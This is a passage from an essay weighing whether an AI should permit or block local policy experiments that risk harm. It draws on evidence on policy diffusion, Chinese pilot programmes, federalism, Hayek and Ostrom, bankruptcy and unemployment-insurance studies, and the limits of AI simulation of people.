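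The rate at which cities adopted failures is more worrying. Suppose the towns copied 30% of successes and 25% of failures, as the cities did with their letters. Copied successes would prevent an expected 600 injuries over twenty years, while copied failures would cause an expected 450 in their first year. If the towns dropped the failures after that year, the trial would still prevent 133 more injuries than it caused. If they took two years, it would cause over 300 more than it prevented.

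Councils would surely be more careful with an ambulance system that had injured 20 people than with a letter that nobody answered. But how often towns copy failures, and how quickly they abandon them, may matter as much as *c*. The American record is discouraging, since states so rarely repeal the laws in the main database DellaVigna and Kim used that the database doesn't record repeals. An AI might therefore do more good by warning towns against copying a failure than by advertising successes, and it could give such warnings without blocking any trial.

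### China's test sites

China has experimented on a larger scale than almost any other country, and its central government does much of the copying. Ministries try a policy in a few places, often in several waves, and then decide whether to extend it to the whole country. Wang and Yang (2025) examine these trials since 1980 in *Policy Experimentation in China*. Their 2021 working paper identifies 633 of them from 19,812 government documents, and about 54% became national policy. The trials therefore work as a filter, since the government dropped nearly half of the policies it had thought promising enough to test.

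But the trials are biased. In 80.7% of them, the test sites were richer on average than comparable places that didn't take part, although the official guidelines call for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this to the ambitions and connections of officials. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were keen to take part, and ministers favoured places run by people they had ties to. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, and this extra spending stopped when the policy went national.

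The central government doesn't fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at test sites that received a windfall from land sales during a trial. The windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy was any good, but policies tested at those sites were more likely to go national. When they did, places similar to the test sites gained substantially more from them than the rest of the country.

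The town's trial might mislead in the same way. A town that volunteers for a difficult new system probably has unusually good ambulance crews, who will try especially hard because everyone is watching. It might have 90 injuries when an ordinary town using the same system would have 110. An AI could avoid this by choosing the test towns at random, but then the towns would no longer be directing their own experiments. It would be better to let the first town try its own idea and, if the results are promising, repeat the trial in a few ordinary towns before the rest copy it.

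In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas began with local governments, and roughly two-thirds of those spread within three years to several other prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. Officials promoted their own inventions to advance their careers, and adoption of a policy fell by about 40% as soon as its inventor left office. Cities were also less likely to learn from each other when their leaders were competing for the same promotions.

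As Beijing tightened its control after 2013, the share of local policies that came from the centre rose by about 30%, and local governments became twice as likely to copy central orders word for word. Central direction can spread a good policy past local rivalries, but it can also impose one where it doesn't fit, as when provinces with little wind had to build wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that for industrial policy the costs of centralization were more than four times the benefits, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output. This supports allowing local variation where conditions differ a great deal. The case is weaker where conditions are similar. A treatment for heart attacks, for example, should work about as well in one town as in another.

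### Local power as a shelter for oppression

In the examples so far, success has meant something nearly everyone wants, such as fewer injuries. But governments can also copy policies that succeed only by the standards of the people in charge. Compulsory sterilization was one such state experiment. Indiana passed the first law in 1907, about thirty other states followed, and surgeons sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws. In *Buck v. Bell*, in 1927, the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman, Carrie Buck, against her will, on the theory that her children would be a burden on society. Brandeis and Sutherland both joined the majority, five years before they took opposite sides in the ice case. More careful study of the results would not necessarily have stopped the sterilizations, because officials counted each operation as a success.

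In his 1964 book *Federalism*, the political scientist William Riker argued that the main beneficiaries of American federalism had been Southern whites, because it left them free to oppress Black people, and that anyone who disapproved of racism should therefore disapprove of federalism. The Southern states did learn from each other. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test, which officials used to keep Black citizens from voting. Over the next twenty years, most other Southern states adopted similar measures. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

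This harm was local in that the rest of the country survived it, but it was crueler than the town's trial and harder to reverse. If the new ambulance system fails, the residents can vote out the council and restore the old one, but Black Mississippians could not vote out the people who had taken away their votes. An experiment with voting rules can destroy a society's means of ending failed policies, so its bad results may last for generations even when everyone can see them.

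The rest of the country often doesn't see local abuses. In *Boundary Control* (2012), Edward Gibson describes provinces that stay authoritarian inside democratic countries, with examples from Argentina, Mexico and the American South. He argues that local rulers survive by keeping conflicts local, while their opponents try to attract national allies. Carlos Juárez and his circle dominated the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero for about half a century, until the national government took over the province in 2004 after the murder of two young women had become a national scandal. An AI that could see into every province would make abuses much harder to hide, but exposing them would be of little use if the AI then treated them as experiments to leave alone.

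Jacob Grumbach thinks that American states have recently become laboratories for weakening democracy. In 2022 he published scores of each state's democracy from 2000 to 2018, based on 51 indicators such as ease of voting and the fairness of electoral districts. He found that Republican control of a state government sharply reduced the state's democracy score, while local party competition and demographic change had little effect. The size of the fall depends on the choice and weighting of indicators. His explanation, that national party coalitions now drive state policy, fits DellaVigna and Kim's evidence that states increasingly copy their political allies.

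Federalism also has progressive defenders. The legal scholar Heather Gerken argues that local power lets people who are a minority nationally govern in places where they are a majority. They can then put their views into practice instead of just arguing for them, as San Francisco did in 2004 when it issued marriage licences to same-sex couples. California's highest court soon declared those licences void, but same-sex marriage became legal nationwide in 2015. Gerken defends a federalism in which a national majority can overrule a state that abuses its power, and she doesn't want to restore the old doctrine of states' rights.

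National power has not always protected the oppressed, either. Northern states began to abolish slavery in the 1770s and 1780s, but the national Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required their help in returning people who had escaped. Several of those states passed laws to obstruct it. Riker's argument is therefore stronger as a case against local control of basic rights than as a case for centralizing everything. Even on basic rights, the national government may not act. The Fifteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to protect Black voters in 1870, but Congress made very little use of it between the end of Reconstruction in the 1870s and the 1950s.

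When Congress did act, the effects were large. In Mississippi, about 7% of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60% were two years later. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by institutions that received federal money, which forced Southern hospitals to admit Black patients on equal terms. The economists Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone estimated that this allowed 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants to survive between 1965 and 1975. The hospitals already knew how to treat these infants, so similar deaths before the change had been preventable.

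The new laws ended one type of local policy, but states kept trying different approaches to schools, taxes and health insurance. DellaVigna and Kim find that new state laws spread faster in the 2000s and 2010s than in earlier decades. This is evidence against a broad reading of premise 3. A government can forbid a particular kind of harm everywhere and still leave states plenty of room to differ, as long as the rule is specific enough that they know what it forbids.

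## What economists say about institutions that adapt

A society that wants its towns or firms to keep trying different things needs rules about who may try something new and what happens when it fails. Some economists think these rules largely explain why some countries grew rich and others didn't. Economists have also measured whether people try fewer things when somebody protects them from the consequences of failure, which bears directly on premise 3.

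### North's adaptive efficiency

Economists usually call an economy efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The economic historian North, in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time*, complains that this kind of theory describes how well an economy uses its resources at one instant, and is a poor guide to a world that keeps changing. The hundred towns could park every ambulance in the best possible place and still be stuck with an inferior way of running emergency care. In his Nobel lecture, North (1993) argues that long-run growth depends on what he calls adaptive efficiency, which is roughly how well a society's rules help it learn, take risks and correct its mistakes.

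North's case for decentralized trials comes from a 1950 article by Armen Alchian. Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty no firm can knowingly maximize its profits, but firms that happen to make money survive and are imitated, while the others close. An industry can therefore improve even if its owners are mostly guessing. North concluded in 1990 that the society that permits "the maximum generation of trials" is the most likely to solve its problems over time (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014). This can't be literally true if trials injure people. On the earlier figures for the towns, a 47th simultaneous trial would do more harm than good.

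Alchian's process also needs something to end the failures. North wanted rules that would remove failed political organisations as well as failed firms. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described how, without such rules, managers in socialist Hungary had little reason to drop a bad product because the state covered the losses of failing enterprises. He called this arrangement a soft budget constraint. People in such an economy can run many trials but learn very little from them, because bad results have no consequences.

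Critics find adaptive efficiency hard to measure. The publisher's description of North's 2005 book defines it as a society's effectiveness in creating institutions that are productive, stable, fair and broadly accepted, yet flexible enough to change. Those qualities can conflict, since a constitution that is easy to amend is less stable, and North gives no formula for weighing them. If economists infer adaptive efficiency from long-run growth, they can't then use it to explain growth. Counts of new firms and bankruptcies are also ambiguous, because a high bankruptcy rate might mean that a country corrects its mistakes quickly or that it makes a lot of them. North admitted that nobody knows how to create adaptive efficiency in the short run. An AI could use the concept as a reminder to look beyond immediate harm, but not as a target.

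### Hayek's three arguments

Friedrich Hayek gave three reasons, over 23 years, for thinking that a central authority can't replace people's own trials. One, in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, is that knowledge is scattered among many people. A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty. A central planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concludes that the people who know the local circumstances should decide, and that they can learn what they need to know about everywhere else from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

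Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully put it into words. An experienced ambulance dispatcher may hear that a caller is in worse trouble than he admits, without being able to explain how she knows. An AI that listened to every call might well learn to do the same, so scattered knowledge is a weaker obstacle for it than for the planning boards Hayek had in mind.

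His second argument is harder to answer with better data. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture (Hayek 2002), treats competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. There is no point in holding a race if everyone knows who will win. On this view, even the residents don't yet know whether they would like to see a doctor on a screen at three in the morning, so no planner could collect the answer from them. Hayek accepted that economists can't directly test his theory in the cases where it matters most, because to check whether competition had found the best methods, they would need to know those methods already. He thought they could at most compare the long-run records of societies that rely on competition and societies that don't.

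The economist Ulrich Witt uses this unpredictability to argue against Hayek in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013). If nobody can foresee what an innovation will lead to, nobody can be sure it will do more good than harm. Witt is right that Hayek's argument shows only that competition discovers things. Premise 4, that these discoveries do more good than harm, needs separate evidence.

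The third argument comes from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), which says that a freedom only one person in a million will use may matter more to everyone else than the freedoms they all use. Nobody can know beforehand who will make a discovery, so the only way to give that person the freedom is to give it to everyone. An AI that let only the most promising councils run trials would therefore sometimes exclude the one with the best idea. But most of Hayek's examples are of people who risk their own money and time, so it doesn't follow that the one in a million should be free to put others at risk of spinal injury.

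Hayek thought that people who fail should still get some help. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a rich society could guarantee everyone security against severe hardship. He objected to guaranteeing people their present income or position, because that stops workers and firms from moving out of activities that no longer pay. Much of the later evidence on protection and risk supports a similar distinction.

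### Ostrom's fishers and police

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres operate independently under some shared rules. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began trying out rules, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked.

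Every September the fishers list who is eligible and the named fishing sites, which are spaced so that a net at one doesn't block fish from reaching the next. Then they draw lots for starting sites. From September to January each boat moves one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so that everyone gets a turn at the best places as the fish migrate. Cheating is rare because a fisher due a good spot will be there to defend it. Ostrom doubted that officials in the capital could have designed this system without spending years on the water. National law helped by recognizing the cooperative's authority over local arrangements and otherwise not interfering.

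The Alanya case supports premise 2, since the fishers' own trials produced a solution that outsiders would probably have missed. The fishers also suffered the consequences of their own mistakes, in lost catch and quarrels, which makes their trials much easier to justify than the town's.

Ostrom's research on police forces is closer to emergency care. Around 1970 she and her colleagues compared three small suburbs of Indianapolis, each with its own police, with similar adjacent neighbourhoods served by the large city force. Residents of the suburbs generally reported better service. Three suburbs are a small sample, but researchers who later studied other American cities also didn't find the advantage that reformers had expected from merging forces. Small and medium-sized forces did well at patrolling and answering calls, while large units did better at services such as crime laboratories.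 The towns could similarly share a laboratory, or an AI, and still run their ambulances differently.

### Europe's useful and bloody divisions

Some historians believe that polycentricity across a continent helped make the modern world rich. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that early modern Europe was unusual in having both many rival states and a single community of scholars who read each other's work. A thinker persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory, or at least send a manuscript there. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his books, but a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his last major work in 1638.

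Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) contrasts Europe, most of which was never reunited after the fall of the western Roman Empire, with China, which one dynasty after another reunited. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese state to continue them. After Portugal turned Columbus down, he could still apply to Spain. This example also shows how badly the argument can go wrong, because the voyage Spain paid for was a catastrophe for the peoples of the Americas, who had no part in the competition between European courts.

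Fragmentation also brought war. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people, many of them through hunger and disease, and some German regions lost more than half their population. Scheidel regards constant war as part of what drove European states to compete. Large empires had terrible wars too, such as the Taiping civil war in nineteenth-century China, which killed at least 20 million people. But Europe's wars were not local harm in the sense that the argument for tolerance requires.

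The thesis is also hard to test because Europe is a single case. India was divided for long periods and had no industrial revolution of its own. Mokyr can answer that division helps only where there is a shared market in ideas, which is plausible but leaves even fewer comparable cases. If he is right, the hundred towns might get the benefit of Europe's divisions without the worst of the harm, because they already share a market in ideas and a national government keeps them from going to war with each other.

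### Cutthroat and cuddly countries

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek says that an egalitarian society could advance by using other people's discoveries, but that its progress would be "borrowed from those who have paid the cost". Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (2017) quotes this passage and builds a model on it. If the model is right, protection and experimentation compete, and the countries that protect people most depend on countries that protect them less.

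The model starts from a familiar problem with insurance. A government can see whether an entrepreneur succeeded, but not how hard she worked. Suppose hard work raises her chance of success from 20% to 50%, and she would need 15 units of well-being to make up for the effort. She will work hard only if success leaves her at least 50 units better off than failure, because a 30-percentage-point increase in her chance of gaining 50 units is worth 15 units (0.3 × 50). If the government narrows the gap to 40 by taxing success and compensating failure, she stops working hard.

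Countries in the model can also copy from the world's technological frontier. The leader's innovation sets every country's long-run growth rate, so a follower that innovates more becomes richer relative to the leader but grows no faster in the long run. This gives the leader a stronger reason to keep a large gap between success and failure, which Acemoglu and colleagues call cutthroat capitalism. Followers can choose a "cuddly" version with a smaller gap, which leaves them poorer than the leader but possibly better off overall, since their citizens bear less risk. If the leader became cuddly too, growth would slow everywhere, so in the model the leader is better off not switching. The 99 towns that wait for one town to run a trial are in much the same position as the followers.

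Acemoglu and colleagues call their ideas speculative, and their evidence from the drug industry is mixed. American drug companies spent 21.8% of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 10.4% for German companies and 8.7% for French ones. Germany and France hold down drug prices, but so does Britain, where companies spent 23.1%. European companies also sell in the American market, so they too profit from high American prices.

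In *Are the Nordic Countries Really Less Innovative Than the US?* (2012), Maliranta, Määttänen and Vihriälä responded to an early version of the model, which had measured innovation partly by patents filed in the United States, where American companies naturally file the most. They instead counted inventions whose owners had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2008 the United States had 48.7 of these per million people, while Denmark had 60.5, Finland 63.9 and Sweden 88.3. Outside electronics and telecommunications, Finnish manufacturing workers produced 13% more per hour than American ones.

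Some of their figures are less favourable to the Nordic countries. Danish manufacturing workers produced 38% less than American ones, and all three countries were behind the United States across the market economy as a whole. Nokia, whose phone business later collapsed, did much of Finland's research at the time. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that countries with generous protection leave the inventing to others. Maliranta and colleagues point out that the Nordic countries tax income from capital at a flat rate and that Sweden has abolished its inheritance tax. So these countries may combine large rewards for people who succeed with protection for those who fail.

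The inequality in the model is between successful and unsuccessful entrepreneurs. Acemoglu and colleagues say explicitly that it does not concern the safety net for people at the bottom. The model also doesn't include a choice between starting a business and keeping a safe job, so it leaves out the main way a safety net might encourage experiments, which is by persuading cautious people to attempt one.

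### A French reform that made failure cheaper

Until 2001, an unemployed person in France who started a business lost her unemployment benefits, even if the business soon failed. A reform then allowed her to go back to her remaining benefits for up to three years. While the business was running, the benefits also topped up a low income to what she would have received without working. The reform helped only people who didn't know how their business would do, because someone certain to earn more than her benefits gained nothing from it, and neither did someone certain to earn less.

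In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) compared 290 industries between 1999 and 2005. The reform should have mattered most in industries where people typically start alone and small, such as taxi driving and personal services, and least in industries such as film production. The number of new firms grew by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter of industries than in the least exposed. The increase was also larger where the share of formerly unemployed founders had risen most, and no such pattern appeared in the four years before the reform.

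Hombert and colleagues found no sign that the new firms were worse, as they should have been if the safety net had mainly attracted careless or untalented people. Firms in the exposed industries were no more likely than before to close within two years and no less likely to hire, and their founders were as well educated. This is evidence against the fear that people stop trying when failure does them less harm, at least at French levels of benefit.

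The reform created fewer jobs than it seemed to. New firms added an estimated 9,000 to 24,000 jobs a year, but small existing firms in the same industries lost nearly as many. The gain was mostly in productivity, since workers in young firms produced about €7,000 a year more than those in the shrinking firms. Most of the extra founders were builders, plumbers, shopkeepers and consultants, so the study is better evidence of people's willingness to take a risk than of invention.

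### How forgiving bankruptcy should be

Research on bankruptcy bears more directly on invention. A company's owners normally don't owe its debts, but banks often make the founder of a small firm guarantee its loans personally. If the firm fails, personal bankruptcy law determines how much the debt limits what she can do next. The photographer Mathew Brady borrowed about $100,000 to make 10,000 plates of the American Civil War, couldn't sell them, lost his studio and died poor. Clarence Saunders, who invented the self-service grocery, went bankrupt in the 1920s under a more lenient law and later founded two more grocery businesses, one of them automated.

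In *Personal Bankruptcy Law and Innovation around the World* (2025), Cumming, Morck and colleagues studied 33 countries outside the United States from 1990 to 2002. Nine of them made it easier for bankrupt people to shed their debts. In those nine, patents rose by 27.6% and the number of firms patenting for the first time rose by 24.1%, relative to the same industries in countries without a reform. Companies that already held many patents showed no such rise. This is consistent with easier debt relief being the cause, because large companies can usually borrow without a personal guarantee. An earlier study of 15 countries by Armour and Cumming found that bankruptcy law significantly affects how many people are self-employed.

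American studies mostly suggest the opposite. States differ in how much property a bankrupt person may keep, and *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation* reports that small firms produced fewer patents in states that protected more. Their patents were also worse on average and varied less in quality. Lenders were probably less willing to lend in those states. Berkowitz and White, in *Bankruptcy and Small Firms' Access to Credit*, found that small firms were more likely to be refused credit in states that let a bankrupt owner keep a home of any value than in states with low limits. Cerqueiro and Penas (2017) found that protection harmed start-ups whose owners had middling wealth but did not affect those with poor or rich owners.

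These results may be compatible, because modern American law already forgave most debts before the states raised their limits. Babina, Koudijs and Li (2025), in *Bankruptcy rules and innovation*, tested this idea on an older and larger change. Before 1898, creditors in many states could pursue a failed debtor's earnings indefinitely. A national law then cancelled the debts of anyone who honestly gave up their assets. Babina and colleagues compared patenting by independent inventors in 39 states where this was a big change with nine where it wasn't. Patenting increased, except in states that already let bankrupt people keep a lot of property, where the effect vanished or perhaps reversed. Nine states make a small comparison group, but the pattern fits their theory that a little protection encourages people to take risks, while a lot of it makes lenders stop lending.

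The same law's stricter treatment of fraud also raised patenting. Lenders could forgive honest failures more easily once courts could seize hidden assets.

Who pays for the protection seems to matter a great deal. Under bankruptcy law, the lender pays and can respond by refusing the next loan. In France, the unemployment insurance fund paid, and Hombert and colleagues found no change in how much the new firms borrowed.

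### Protecting jobs and protecting workers

Protection can also discourage experiments by making them expensive to end, since a large company that shuts down a failed project usually has to dismiss people. Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste collected data on 250 large restructurings in Europe and the United States, as Conversable Economist (2026) describes. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* puts the cost of dismissals at 31 months' pay in Germany, 7 in the United States and 2 or 3 in Denmark and Switzerland. Companies spend much less on technology and biotech research where restructuring is expensive, with spending at 0.1% of national income in Italy compared with 3% in Switzerland.

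That correlation could have other causes, such as Switzerland's large drug companies. But Denmark, which is hardly cutthroat, offers further evidence. Under its policy of "flexicurity", employers can dismiss workers cheaply, and the state then gives those workers generous benefits and help in finding work. Coatanlem and Coste report that private research rose sharply after Denmark adopted the policy. German law, by contrast, protects workers largely by making it expensive to dismiss them. The Danish policy leaves companies free to drop what fails, as North wanted, and the security it gives workers is close to the kind that Hayek was willing to guarantee.

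### Preventing the attempt and softening the failure

Premise 3 says that preventing harm reduces variation, which is clearly true if the AI prevents harm by blocking trials. The premise is much weaker if the AI lets people try things and then limits the damage, because people in France and in most of the countries with new bankruptcy laws tried more when failure cost them less. If the AI prevented even half of the extra injuries from a failure, the expected injuries from the town's trial year would fall from 17 to 8.

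But the entrepreneurs in these studies chose the risk, bore it themselves and received the protection. In the town, the council decides whether to run a trial, but patients bear the risk of injury. Protecting patients leaves the council with good reason to choose carefully, provided that voters can still see the figures. Protecting councillors from blame would also encourage trials, including reckless ones. That protection would have to be nearly complete, because the mayor who had a 70% chance of re-election if she changed nothing would run the trial only if her chance after a failure were above 67%. Voters would then hardly be punishing failure, and the town would have a political version of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

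Injuries can also be softened only so far. A court can cancel a debt completely because the lender takes over the loss, but nobody can take over a patient's spinal injury, and compensation only makes it easier to live with. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for trials that hurt people too quickly for the AI to step in and too badly for doctors to repair the damage, because the AI can prevent those injuries only by stopping the experiment.

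## Whether a far more capable AI would still need human experiments

Stopping the town's trial deprives society of knowledge only if the AI doesn't already have that knowledge and couldn't get it another way. A far more capable AI might be able to forecast the result from the records of other emergency services, simulate the town and its patients, or design trials so small that they injure almost no one. If these methods worked for most questions, the AI's forecasts would miss too little for premise 1 to matter, and premise 2 would no longer hold, because societies wouldn't depend on varied human behaviour for their adaptations. According to this substitution objection, societies need what experiments teach, but no one has to get hurt for them to learn it.

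### If the AI were 99.9% sure of failure

Suppose the AI improves until it is 99.9% sure that the town's new system will fail. If every town would copy a success, the remaining 0.1% chance is almost exactly enough for the trial to break even. It would cause an expected 19.97 extra injuries and prevent an expected 20. But if the chance of copying is only 12%, as the record of American cities suggests, the trial would prevent an expected 2.4, which leaves almost no case for it when counting only expected injuries.

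The same improvement would help the towns find plans that work. If a hundred plans each seem to have a 10% chance of success, about ten will work. An AI that could identify those ten would let the towns adopt them without injuring people in trials of the other ninety. Society would then lose no discoveries if the AI blocked the failures, at least among plans that somebody had thought of, and the AI could think of more.

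The AI's 99.9% confidence could be wrong, though. Suppose it blocks a thousand plans on different subjects, each with stakes like the town's. If its confidence is justified, about one plan would have worked, and that success could have prevented roughly as many injuries as the 999 failures would have caused. If the AI is slightly overconfident and ten would have worked, running all thousand would have prevented up to 200,000 injuries and caused fewer than 20,000. An AI that blocks every plan never learns which is true, because it never sees the results that could show it was wrong.

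The AI could test its confidence with less risk of harm by forecasting the results of old trials it hasn't seen, or by letting towns try plans it rejected in areas where failure does little damage, such as school timetables. A good record on these tests would be reassuring about its judgment on ambulances, but not conclusive.

In a small trial, a harmful system can be hard to tell from a good one. If the town tried its new system on a tenth of its patients, the old way would lead to about 10 serious injuries a year among them, a bad new system to 12 and a good one to 9. In about a third of years, the bad system would lead to 10 injuries or fewer and so look no worse than the old way. In a full-sized trial, the chance of that would be 3–4%. The AI could get around this by measuring something more common than injuries, such as minutes lost before treatment or errors that a paramedic caught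 in time, if it already understands how delays and errors lead to injuries.

### Technical facts

AI is most likely to replace human trial and error on technical questions. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 manifesto from Thinking Machines, which makes customisable AI models, gives chess and mathematics as fields where intelligence alone is enough. The strongest chess programs learn purely by playing themselves, and AI models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. In both fields the goal is fixed and easy to state, and nobody holds hidden knowledge. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole board. Some questions about emergency care are similar. An AI could work out how long ambulances would take on each route, or whether the video link can carry fifty calls at once, without putting a patient at risk.

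Good predictions don't always replace experiments. The AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which once took long laboratory work. Yet *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the rate at which laboratories determine these shapes has hardly changed. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with their experiments. This may show that they still need the experiments, or only that laboratories change their habits slowly. There is little pressure to stop these experiments, because they don't injure anyone. An ambulance trial can harm patients, so people would have a strong reason to switch to prediction as soon as it was good enough.

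### Whether AI answers Hayek

Much of what a planner would need to know is scattered among many people. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could do without those people's decisions. Ludwig von Mises began this dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, by arguing that without private ownership, machines and materials would have no real market prices, so a planner could not compare ways of using them. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) observes that this procedure was already an algorithm. Friedrich Hayek then shifted the argument to this scattered knowledge.

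AI has revived the dispute. According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu recently asked whether AI undermines the main argument against central planning. Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) quotes a passage from the newspaper saying that a super-AI with data on every recorded transaction "would surely bury Hayek".

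Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give this idea a more exact form. They model a headquarters with several local managers, such as a café chain. If a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood can't be passed on, she should own the café, because whatever she learns about local tastes then raises what she could earn without the chain, and she has more reason to learn it. AI changes this in two ways. It can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters handle more sites at once. Once local knowledge can travel, central control is certain to do better in the model if

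λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of managers and *K* is the number of sites headquarters can handle. The multiplier λ is how much more a manager's effort contributes when headquarters coordinates the sites, and α is the share of its value that she could produce without headquarters. For a hundred towns with α at one half, λ has to exceed 15.1 if the centre can handle ten towns, but only 1.51 if it can handle all hundred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that firms were already moving this way before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

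This seriously challenges the idea that only local people can use local knowledge. But baking cookies on schedule is part of running a known business well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, which is also when a society most needs experiments. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well spread power, since much unwritten expertise belongs to headquarters and AI could pass it to the branches. He cites a study in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. If he is right, a small council with a good AI could design a plan that once required a national ministry, and the towns might run more and better trials.

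Defenders of markets have answered the newspaper's challenge in different ways. Saifedean Ammous, in a post published by the Property and Freedom Society, thinks Hayek chose the wrong argument and that the real problem is ownership. An official who doesn't bear the losses of a bad plan cannot properly calculate its costs, he argues, however much data he has. He notes that Amazon plans for hundreds of millions of people, while socialism failed in tiny Estonia. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, argue that prices don't exist until people bargain, so no machine could collect them beforehand. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling similarly distinguishes data from knowledge, which she thinks depends on people's own judgments of what they would give up. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI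 strengthens some kinds of planning but insists that predicting something is different from discovering it.

These replies show that a larger database would not be enough, but they don't rule out an AI that could anticipate what a market or a trial would reveal. Tomorrow's weather doesn't exist yet either, and forecasters predict it fairly well because they can model the process that produces it. An AI that could model how buyers and sellers behave could predict many prices the same way. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, whom Boettke and Giguère quote, hopes to model the world economy using data from every business on Earth. How far AI can replace the town's trial therefore depends heavily on how well it can predict what people will do.

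The need for human experiments also depends on whether the AI can learn what small groups know but rarely write down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Harry Collins and Simon Thorne's argument that scientists rely on conversation within small expert groups to decide which papers to take seriously, and that language models can't currently access those conversations. The staff of an ambulance station probably make some judgments this way too, and an AI might learn them only by listening in.

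### How well simulated people predict real ones

Researchers have begun to test whether a language model can stand in for people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched their answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as they did themselves when they retook it two weeks later. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

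A harder test the same year produced worse results. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave language models extensive data about members of an American survey panel, then compared these "digital twins" with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged only about 0.2. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of the average answer. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's. That would be a serious fault in a simulation of emergency care, because the patients at greatest risk may be unusual, such as a man too embarrassed to describe his symptoms to a screen.

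Simulations may also work better for some populations than others. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) cites research in which telling a model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to those of people there for 71–81% of countries. Large gaps remained, particularly in poorer regions.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But the researchers could check the simulations only because they had answers from real people. Checking a forecast of how residents will feel after five years with a new kind of emergency care requires some residents to live with it for five years.

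### What people value after living with a change

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. Having a child, for example, can teach a person what parenthood is like, which she couldn't have known beforehand, and change what she cares about. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should join them, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

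Philosophers such as Richard Pettigrew reply that people can still decide rationally by using evidence about others. If 80% of similar people are glad they had children, someone deciding whether to have them has a reason to expect that she would be glad too. Paul doesn't deny that such evidence is useful, but thinks someone who relied on it alone would lose touch with her own point of view in one of the most important decisions of her life.

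Unlike the would-be parent, an AI assessing the town's plan needs to predict how the residents will judge their new system, which it can do without knowing what being a patient is like. Paul's argument is therefore a smaller obstacle for the AI than for the residents. But Pettigrew's kind of evidence comes from people who have already lived through the change, and nobody has yet lived through a really new way of living. Hedoin's *AI and Individuality* discusses a small example from the philosopher Carlo Cordasco, who found that AI let him explore an argument in an afternoon instead of a fortnight. He also dropped bad questions sooner because he had put less work into them, a benefit he hadn't planned. Cordasco adds that the main drawback, less practice at defending a position out loud, was easy to describe because it reduced a skill he already had. If new benefits are generally harder to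 describe than new drawbacks, an AI that asked people what they wanted might systematically underrate new ways of living.

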